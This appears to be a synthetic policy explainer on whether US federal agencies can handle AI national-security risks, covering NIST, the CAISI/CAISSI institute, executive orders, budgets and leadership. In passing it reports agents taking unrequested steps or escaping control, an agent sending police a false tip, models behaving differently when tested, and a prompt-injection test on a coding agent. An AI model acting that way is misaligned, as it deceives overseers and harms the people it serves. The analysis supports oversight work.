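# The US federal government's capacity to handle AI national-security risks, and the case against leaving them to the states

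## The risks, the agencies and what is meant by capacity

Several United States federal bodies share the work of examining frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Some test models, others advise the president or try to coordinate the rest, and a few can give companies binding orders. No single agency decides whether an AI system endangers national security. This arrangement came under strain in 2026, when American developers disclosed that their models had taken part in cyberattacks and the administration intervened in the release of several new models.

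States have their own AI laws, which Congress could preempt, or displace with a federal law. One argument for preemption is that experts are scarce, so many state governments sharing them would oversee AI worse than a single government would. This argument rests on the assumption that the federal government has the means to do the job. Whether it does depends on the risks, the agencies that handle them and the powers those agencies have.

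### Which risks count

Federal AI policy in 2026 centres on the danger that models will help with cyberattacks. A model that can find flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. In May, the Mexican business magazine Expansión reported in *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had kept a model named Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding such flaws. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared the order's approach to how governments already treat sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. The order provides for a category of "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Even a dangerous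 model would fall outside that category if it were strong in biology but weak at hacking.

The main worry about AI and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons is that a model will give a would-be attacker knowledge they lack. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with doing it without the model. A model that repeats a textbook adds little uplift, while one that can explain why a laboratory step failed may add a good deal. Uplift is harder to test for nuclear weapons because much of the knowledge needed to grade a model's answers is secret, so a tester without a security clearance may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one.

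Foreign models pose a different problem because they put their users at risk. A company or government office may build software on a foreign model that has a hidden flaw. For example, the model might tend to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears, or its safeguards might be so weak that an outsider can easily take control of it. Such flaws can be deliberate or accidental.

The last of the usual cases involves no human attacker. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human prompting, may take steps that nobody asked for. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), these include controls to keep models from breaking into technical systems in unintended ways, and monitoring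 for cyber, biological and chemical threats. Some mistakes by agents harm the public without threatening national security. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), mentioned an agent that had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

Consumer, privacy and employment harms differ from national-security risks. They include a chatbot misleading a customer, a lender's software wrongly rejecting an applicant, a firm collecting personal data without consent, and a clerk losing a job to automation. These harms may affect far more people than a cyberattack does, but they fall on individuals, who can usually complain to a regulator or sue afterwards, and the evidence can mostly be made public. National-security risks threaten the state's ability to defend itself, or very many people at once, and suing afterwards may be of little use.

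Consumer harms and national-security risks can overlap. In section 4 of the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The laws he named cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Suppose a gang uses an AI agent to break into a hospital group's network and copy patient records. The patients have lost their privacy and may lose money, which is an ordinary consumer harm. If the agent can also shut down the hospital's systems, or if the gang works for a foreign intelligence service, the break-in is also a matter for the security agencies.

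Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is a case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model defeats a particular defence could help an attacker. The case for withholding a finding that a model's safeguards are poor is weaker.

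### The agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, takes measurements and writes voluntary standards and guidelines for companies. It houses the federal AI institute, which began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The institute tests frontier models with their developers' consent. The Commerce Department does have regulatory power, chiefly through export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners.

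The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of Defense, also now called the "Department of War". It gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, it leads the classified testing of models' cyber capabilities, and its director determines which models are covered frontier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal systems. It can issue binding directives to other federal agencies but not to AI developers. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project and contributes scientific and nuclear expertise.

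The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), directed by Michael Kratsios as of October 2026, advises the president on science and coordinates policy across departments. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for security and foreign policy, and its staff coordinates the departments that carry out that policy. Science and security policy overlap on AI. In January 2025, Trump told the science adviser, the national security adviser and a special adviser for AI and crypto to draft a national AI plan together (Federal Register, 2025). The National Cyber Director, also in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy.

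On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a newer coordinating body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to STL.News, in *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, and officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The Force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend what part the federal government should play.

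On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order changes no statute, and for now it gives the new term the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order is why the institute has its latest name and why the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* that the office's programs would continue as before.

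### Four kinds of legal instrument

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president usually signs. It can impose duties on private companies, set penalties for violations and create an agency that later presidents cannot abolish on their own. Undoing a statute takes another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. Agencies can also write binding regulations, but only where a statute gives them the power.

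An executive order is a written directive from the president to executive branch officials. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* notes that these orders are numbered and published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An order can tell an agency to use powers it already has, but it cannot give the agency new powers or money that Congress has not granted. The president who signed it, or the next one, can revoke it in a day. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months later. MeriTalk reported that another order that week set up a mechanism to remove actions agencies had already taken under Biden's order. Revoked policies can also return. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order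 he had rescinded.

A national security memorandum is also a presidential directive, but it is addressed to the defence and intelligence agencies, and the president may classify some or all of it. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, of June 5, 2026, directs those agencies to work with industry so that their staff have broad access to the most advanced models, and directs several of them to help companies secure data centres. A president can replace such a memorandum as easily as an executive order, and outsiders may take longer to learn that it has been replaced.

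The weakest instrument is the voluntary agreement, under which a developer gives the government access to its models without any law requiring it, and either side can withdraw. In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the directives of the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI plan. Executive Order 14409 also relies on consent. It asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a major developer may decline.

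The September accord has the same weakness, though it now has some deadlines. On December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter warned signatories that breaking a public commitment could bring a claim of deceptive practice, or action by the securities regulator if a listed company has misled its investors. Those remedies can punish a company for a false promise, but they do not oblige any company to make a promise or to keep a model off the market.

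### What capacity means

Capacity is what a government needs to handle a risk, and it has five parts. Expertise means people who can work out what a model can do, and the methods and computers they need to do so. Access means obtaining the model, preferably before release and with its safeguards reduced, as well as any secret information needed to interpret the results. Authority is the legal power to require a test, a repair or a delay from a developer. Coordination means that findings reach the officials who make decisions, and that agencies do not make conflicting demands of a company. Independence means that evaluators can reach an unwelcome conclusion and report it without a politician or a company altering it first.

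A body can be strong in one of these and have almost none of another, and the federal institute is the clearest example. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, including some of unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the institute's small staff as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The institute therefore has expertise and a fair amount of access, but it has no authority, because neither the developers nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to act on what it finds.

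The Department of Commerce shows the opposite combination. Its leaders had the legal power to restrict two Anthropic models in 2026 and used it. By Transformer's account, the decision resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president. The institute appears to have tested one of the models only days before the model went offline, and the results seem to have had little influence. That account rests partly on unnamed sources and on other outlets' reporting. If it is right, the government had both the knowledge and the power but failed to use the knowledge to guide its decision.

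Fixing one part of the government's capacity can damage another. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the institute to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that officials closer to the president might alter or mute the institute's findings, while others thought the institute might gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Interference would be less of a concern if outsiders could compare the institute's reports with the decisions that followed, but the institute had stopped publishing its model assessments in June.

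A government can also have capacity on paper that it does not use. NIST's AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on how to measure AI, grew to about 280 members after its launch in 2024. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that it could find no public record of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The group may have done useful work in private, but its size is not evidence that it did. Executive Order 14409 called for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to collect information on AI-related vulnerabilities, with a deadline of July 2, 2026. A week after that date, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run it in the 2027 budget.

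## NIST and voluntary standards

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, which kept the country's official weights and measures. Much of its work is still measurement science. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and publishes methods that let two laboratories measure the same thing and get the same answer. AI testing also needs methods that produce consistent results. If two testers disagree about whether a model can break into a network, officials have little basis for a decision until someone works out why the results differ.

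NIST can recommend a test but cannot make a company run it. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) describes it as a non-regulatory agency, which means it does not license, inspect or fine AI developers. Congress kept to that approach in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act directed NIST to support measurements, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, and gave it two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A president cannot revoke this mandate alone because it is in a statute.

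### How NIST makes a document

NIST usually starts with a request for information or a concept paper, which sets out a problem and invites suggestions. It often holds workshops too. Its staff then write an initial public draft, which anyone can comment on, typically for 45 to 60 days. They revise the text, sometimes issue a second draft, and send the final version to an internal review board for approval.

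NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own needs. The agency took comments on it from August 7 to October 6. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, with comments open until December 18.

NIST seeks broad agreement but, unlike international standards bodies, does not put its text to a vote, and it can turn down a popular suggestion. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, quoted Jessica Newman of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, who complained that NIST had ignored requests from many groups to add harm to workers to its list of generative AI risks.

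### The AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, NIST published the framework that Congress had asked for. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply it. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and the people it could harm, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds.

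Suppose a federal pension agency wants to buy a coding agent to maintain its payment software. Under Govern, the agency names an official responsible for the agent's mistakes and requires a programmer to review all code before it goes live. Under Map, its staff list everything the agent can reach, such as source code, passwords and pensioners' records. They notice that the agent also reads error reports from the public, so an attacker could hide an instruction in one. Under Measure, they give the agent 200 old bugs from the agency's files and count how many it fixes and how many new security holes it creates. They also plant hidden instructions in 200 error reports, and the agent follows six of them. Under Manage, the agency can refuse to buy the product, or it can buy it but cut off its access to passwords and public reports, log what it does, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates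 the model.

The framework leaves each organisation to judge whether six failures in 200 are too many, since a failure rate that a games company could tolerate might be disastrous in a pension system. This makes the framework usable almost anywhere, but two agencies can both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

In July 2024 NIST added a companion text for generative AI, with more than 200 suggested actions across twelve kinds of risk. The twelve include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as privacy, bias and intellectual property. Miller reported that NIST concentrated on risks for which it already had evidence, partly because the science of measuring AI was immature. That was defensible for a general guide, but it left much of the work on frontier models to later texts.

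### Guidance for frontier models and agents

The federal institute inside NIST writes most of these later texts, in a series numbered AI 800. Several are still drafts.

| Text | Subject | Latest known version, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | AI risks in any organisation | Final, January 2023 |
| Generative AI Profile | Risks of generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
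| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful general-purpose models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Final, February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Final, March 2026 |
| AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Designing a test for a particular use | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
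| SP 2400-102 | Attacks on AI agents and defences | Initial public draft, November 2026 |

AI 800-1 deals most directly with the national-security risks. It advises developers to anticipate how someone might misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the model from theft, and delay its release until the risk is under control. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists March 15, 2025 as the deadline for comments on the second draft. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

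AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on the institute's experience of testing frontier models with American developers. It advises evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reported that NIST considers benchmarks best for structured tasks with checkable answers, and weaker where the task keeps changing or a person takes part. A benchmark can therefore show whether a model can correctly describe the steps of a laboratory procedure, but it is a poor guide to uplift, which depends on whether a novice could carry out those steps with the model's help.

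AI 800-3 concerns how much a benchmark score proves. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, would give the same answers every time, and the evaluator cares only about those questions, its accuracy is exactly 80%. If the questions are a sample of all the questions on the subject, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the model's accuracy on the whole subject could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. In *New Report*, which introduced AI 800-3, NIST described its analysis of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and warned that one model might clearly beat another on a benchmark's own questions without being measurably better at questions of that kind. An official needs this distinction to judge whether a Chinese model has overtaken an American one. NIST also proposed estimating each question's difficulty together with each model's ability, which narrows the range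 of plausible accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), covers the monitoring of AI systems after release. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It explains that testing before release is not enough because the same prompt can produce different behaviour, users do things that testers did not foresee, and some models can detect a test and may behave differently during it. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, stays in service, suits its users, resists attack and misuse, complies with the rules and benefits society. The report is final, but it sets no standard. It records what practitioners cannot yet do well, such as share information about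 incidents or spot deceptive behaviour, and their repeated requests for more guidance.

In February 2026 NIST started the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, it aims to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because an agent often uses its user's password, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent deleted a file. A NIST concept paper on the problem drew more than 600 responses. On October 27 NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published ten principles. Under these, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent has its own identity, holds only limited and temporary access that its owner can revoke, and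 leaves a record that it cannot alter. NIST conceded that existing technology does not fully meet all ten principles. A practical guide is due to follow.

NIST also runs tests itself. In July 2026 a division separate from the institute launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a platform on which developers submit models and other organisations supply the test data. NIST keeps the data hidden so that developers cannot train models on the answers. NIST (2026) announced that the first three tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The platform opened with results from one model, but NIST hopes to add hundreds of tasks and to handle sensitive unclassified data. None of the first tasks measures hacking or weapons knowledge, so for now only the platform's testing method is relevant to national security.

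### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST's voluntary standards can become mandatory for companies that sell to the government. Federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use, require contractors to implement NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The article predicts that NIST's draft on the security of AI data centres, open for comment until September 25, 2026, will be written into contracts too.

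A newer example is the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare AI models. In March 2026, GSA and the federal institute signed a memorandum of understanding on testing. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), the institute will help GSA assess how people work with models on the platform, write guidelines for testing before an agency adopts a model, and provide tools to measure how well the model performs afterwards.

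The memorandum gives agencies expertise but requires nothing of vendors. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that a separate draft contract clause from GSA would let the government test a vendor's system for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. If GSA adopts the clause, a vendor that refuses a test will be in breach of contract. The draft would also make vendors accept use of their technology for any lawful government purpose, which might force a developer to drop its own restrictions. The government's buying power can therefore weaken safeguards as well as enforce tests, and it gives the government little influence over developers that do not want federal customers.

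Private contracts can work the same way. A bank might require a software supplier to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, and could sue if the supplier did not. Betancourt noted that even without such a term, customers, investors and regulators tend to see companies that follow NIST's guidance as more responsible.

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. It can treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would do, but a company that follows common practice does not necessarily avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them. In Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm predicted that plaintiffs and regulators would use even a preliminary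 NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity to judge what is reasonable, though courts do not have to agree.

State legislatures can give NIST documents legal effect directly. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review if it also substantially complies with NIST's generative AI guidance or a similar framework.

### Whether a standards body suits security work

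NIST's lack of enforcement power helps it win cooperation, because a developer can discuss an embarrassing weakness with it without giving evidence to an agency that could impose a fine. Companies are also more likely to use guidance they helped write. NIST's reputation extends abroad. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, referred readers to NIST's AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents, though NIST had issued that text as a draft.

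NIST's drafts are public, so outsiders can criticise a method before anyone relies on it. Some other federal work on AI testing is not public, which prevents this criticism. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework, despite having settled a lawsuit over them in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

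NIST's neutrality is limited because it belongs to a cabinet department. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. Those topics have little to do with cyberattacks, but the recommendation showed that the White House was willing to direct the content of a technical document.

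Critics of NIST's pace have good examples. NIST asked for early comments on a new edition of its information security handbook in January 2024 and published the first draft in October 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision*, 2026). Developers release several generations of frontier models in that time. Staff turnover is unlikely to help. Four of the eight people who wrote AI 800-4 had left NIST by the time it was published.

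NIST can work faster when it has a deadline. Biden's order of October 2023 gave it 270 days to produce guidance on generative AI, and it published the final text on the last day. Victoria Pillitteri, a NIST manager, said that speed was the administration's priority and that everything had to move faster, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In October 2026, five months after a workshop on AI incidents, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents bypass their controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The wider programme of guidance on AI incidents has no deadlines, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* noted, and may take much longer.

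Secrecy is a harder problem for NIST than speed. NIST warns people who comment on its drafts that their comments may become public under freedom of information law, so a company is unlikely to describe an unfixed flaw in them. A nuclear scientist is not allowed to discuss classified material in public. NIST can publish a general method for measuring uplift, but cleared staff elsewhere have to apply it to classified subjects.

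Making NIST faster or more secretive would not give it authority over developers. Congress could require developers to use NIST's methods and have another agency enforce the requirement, much as purchasing rules made SP 800-53 binding on contractors. NIST would then keep its non-regulatory role, which makes companies willing to talk to it.

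## The federal AI institute: mandate, money and independence

The federal institute has no statute of its own. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST in November 2023, under the executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025. The institute survived because a department can keep an office that neither a statute nor an executive order requires. But the lack of a statute also lets a Commerce Secretary rename the institute or change its tasks without asking Congress.

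The institute's original work was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and form a consortium of companies and researchers, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* lists Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, from February 2024, and gives the first budget as $10 million.

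### The mandate since June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute from AISI to CAISI, dropping the word "safety". MeriTalk reported that he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's own standards had always been voluntary.

Much of the institute's work stayed the same. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would keep writing guidance and testing systems for safety and vulnerabilities. The Department of Commerce kept the institute inside NIST, and voluntary agreements with developers remained part of its job.

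The purpose of the institute's work changed. Lutnick wanted it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and he made it the industry's main government contact for testing. He also expanded its work on foreign models, asking it to look for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system, and to track how widely people adopt foreign AI. Abroad, it was to argue against regulation of American technology that the administration considered burdensome.

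The mandate tells the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The institute has also worked on a more speculative danger that a strict reading of the mandate might exclude, an AI agent escaping its operator's control. It co-wrote NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance for developers whose agents bypass their controls.

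A bigger difficulty is that the institute has to promote American AI as well as test it. In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed its five focus areas in a presentation (NIST, 2026). The first two were to spread AI through the American economy and to encourage other countries to adopt American AI. The others were to track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries. An office that wants foreigners to buy American models has a reason to play down those models' flaws. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in the 1970s when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The institute's conflict is milder because it does not license anything, but its findings are still useful only if people believe them.

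NIST does not appear to have announced the date on which CAISI became CAISSI, but the change came between September 29, 2026, when Trump signed the order on the term "Super Intelligence", and October 12, when CNA used the institute's new name. NIST's web page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

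According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order tells the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and to say whether it should be broader than the existing definition of AI. A broader definition might change which systems the institute's mandate covers, but it would not become law unless Congress passed it.

### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is no more than its reported first budget in 2024, although the institute has since taken on more work and prices have risen. The fiscal year ended on September 30, and in November the Associated Press still gave the annual allocation as $10 million in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

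Transformer put the institute's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. This combines $10 million from Congress with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. Only the money from Congress is an appropriation that might be repeated. When the loan runs out, the institute's funding will fall back to $10 million a year unless Congress gives it more.

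The loan also explains most of the disagreement about how the institute's funding compares with that of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The Associated Press wrote that the American institute's allocation was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer wrote that the UK institute had almost six times the funding. A British budget of about $84 million would fit both claims after rounding, since it is 8.4 times $10 million and 5.6 times $15 million.

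Neither article gives the British budget in pounds or an exchange rate. At an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound, $84 million is about £63 million, and a ten-cent change in the rate would change that figure by about £5 million. If both articles used similar rates, the exchange rate cannot explain why one ratio is eight and the other six.

Staff numbers are less certain. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US institute but gave no headcount for either, and the Associated Press mentioned departures from the US institute. If the UK institute has 5.6 times the money and more than three times the staff, it spends up to 1.9 times as much per employee. Some of the difference may go to computing or outside research.

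The UK institute seems to get results from its larger budget. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American one. This is weak evidence about the quality of the American work, because a developer can fix a flaw that the institute reports privately without mentioning it publicly.

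The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that the federal AI institute would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the White House's AI Action Plan asks of it on the country's readiness for AI. The UK institute seems to receive about the same amount. IFP compared the sum to the price of one F-35A fighter. It wants Congress to raise the federal institute's appropriation and create a foundation that could help NIST recruit. A foundation might bring in money faster than Congress does, but donations from AI developers would give the federal institute a new conflict of interest.

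OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A developer can have good reasons to want a competent government tester, including that an outside assessment of its models is more believable than its own. It may also prefer a tester without legal powers to a regulator.

### Leadership and publication in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer reported that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, later wrote that many believed the same. Both accounts report other people's beliefs about the motive, so the motive is less certain than the removal. Burns would also have had a conflict of interest to manage, because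 he had just left a company that the institute tests, but the administration could have considered that before he started.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had advised the deputy commerce secretary, led the Department of Energy's Office of Science and worked at MITRE. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, relayed a July 20 Axios report that Fall had resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. If so, his departure is not evidence of a dispute, but CAISI had no permanent director during the months when the White House was deciding how to handle Mythos.

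Arvind Raman became acting director within weeks of becoming head of NIST. NIST (2026) announced his Senate confirmation on July 6, and he had been dean of engineering at Purdue University until then. Commerce officials told reporters in July that they expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that there was still none, and the administration does not appear to have named one by early December.

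In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, Transformer reported. The removal does not cancel the agreements, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check what the companies agreed to.

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (relayed in Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Transformer described the halt as covering the institute's model assessments in general.

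The halt cannot have been total. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released its findings on July 17. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The administration may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or relaxed it within weeks. The October guidance on agents shows that the institute can also still publish advice to developers, so the Associated Press went too far in writing that the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

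Khanna made a narrower complaint in an August 13 letter to Lutnick, asking why the institute had no permanent leader and why it had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The July report is consistent with his complaint, since a report can cover a model's hacking ability and safeguards without covering how it answers questions about Tiananmen Square. As a member of the House minority, Khanna could not force the department to answer.

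The usual reason for secrecy is that a finding could help an attacker. That hardly applies to the political slant of a Chinese chatbot that anyone can download and question. The administration could publish a rule for what the institute withholds, so that outsiders could tell whether it withheld a finding for security or for convenience.

### The reporting line to the White House

The White House seems to have become involved in running the institute well before November. According to CNA's account of a report in The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios of OSTP and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the institute with him about six months before October 12. That would be around the time of Burns's removal. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House in October would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

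A senior Commerce official described this arrangement as Lutnick's invitation, while a White House official cited the coordination problems and wanted the institute's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. Both officials spoke anonymously and had an interest in protecting their institution's reputation.

In November the Associated Press reported that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from reprisals. The story did not name the office, so the request may be the October plan in another form or a wider arrangement. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute, and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from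 his council of science and technology advisers.

An informal reporting line makes it hard to know who is responsible for a finding. On paper, the staff answer to Raman, who answers to Lutnick. Suppose testers conclude that a model's safeguards are too weak for release, and a White House adviser asks them to soften the wording before Raman sees it. Raman might approve the text in good faith, and a congressional committee that questioned him later might learn nothing about the change. If the adviser's role were part of a formal reporting line, the committee would at least know whom to question.

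The Associated Press story gives no example of the altered findings that critics fear. The halt to publication did keep findings quiet, but it is unclear whether officials ordered it to please companies or to protect secrets. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would make such decisions. The removal of one director after four days will probably discourage many of them from applying.

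The institute apparently lacked influence over the Anthropic decision, which lends some support to the opposite view, that being closer to the president would give it more weight. Testers who work near his advisers might find it easier to explain a result before a decision is made. There is less sign that being closer would bring more money, since Congress sets the institute's appropriation, which had not changed by November.

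The UK institute shows that a testing body can be close to the government and still have its findings made public. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Like the American institute, it has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer judged that it had more influence across its government. Developers still include its findings in their public reports. The comparison suggests that closeness to the government matters less than whether the institute has a settled leader and can make its findings public.

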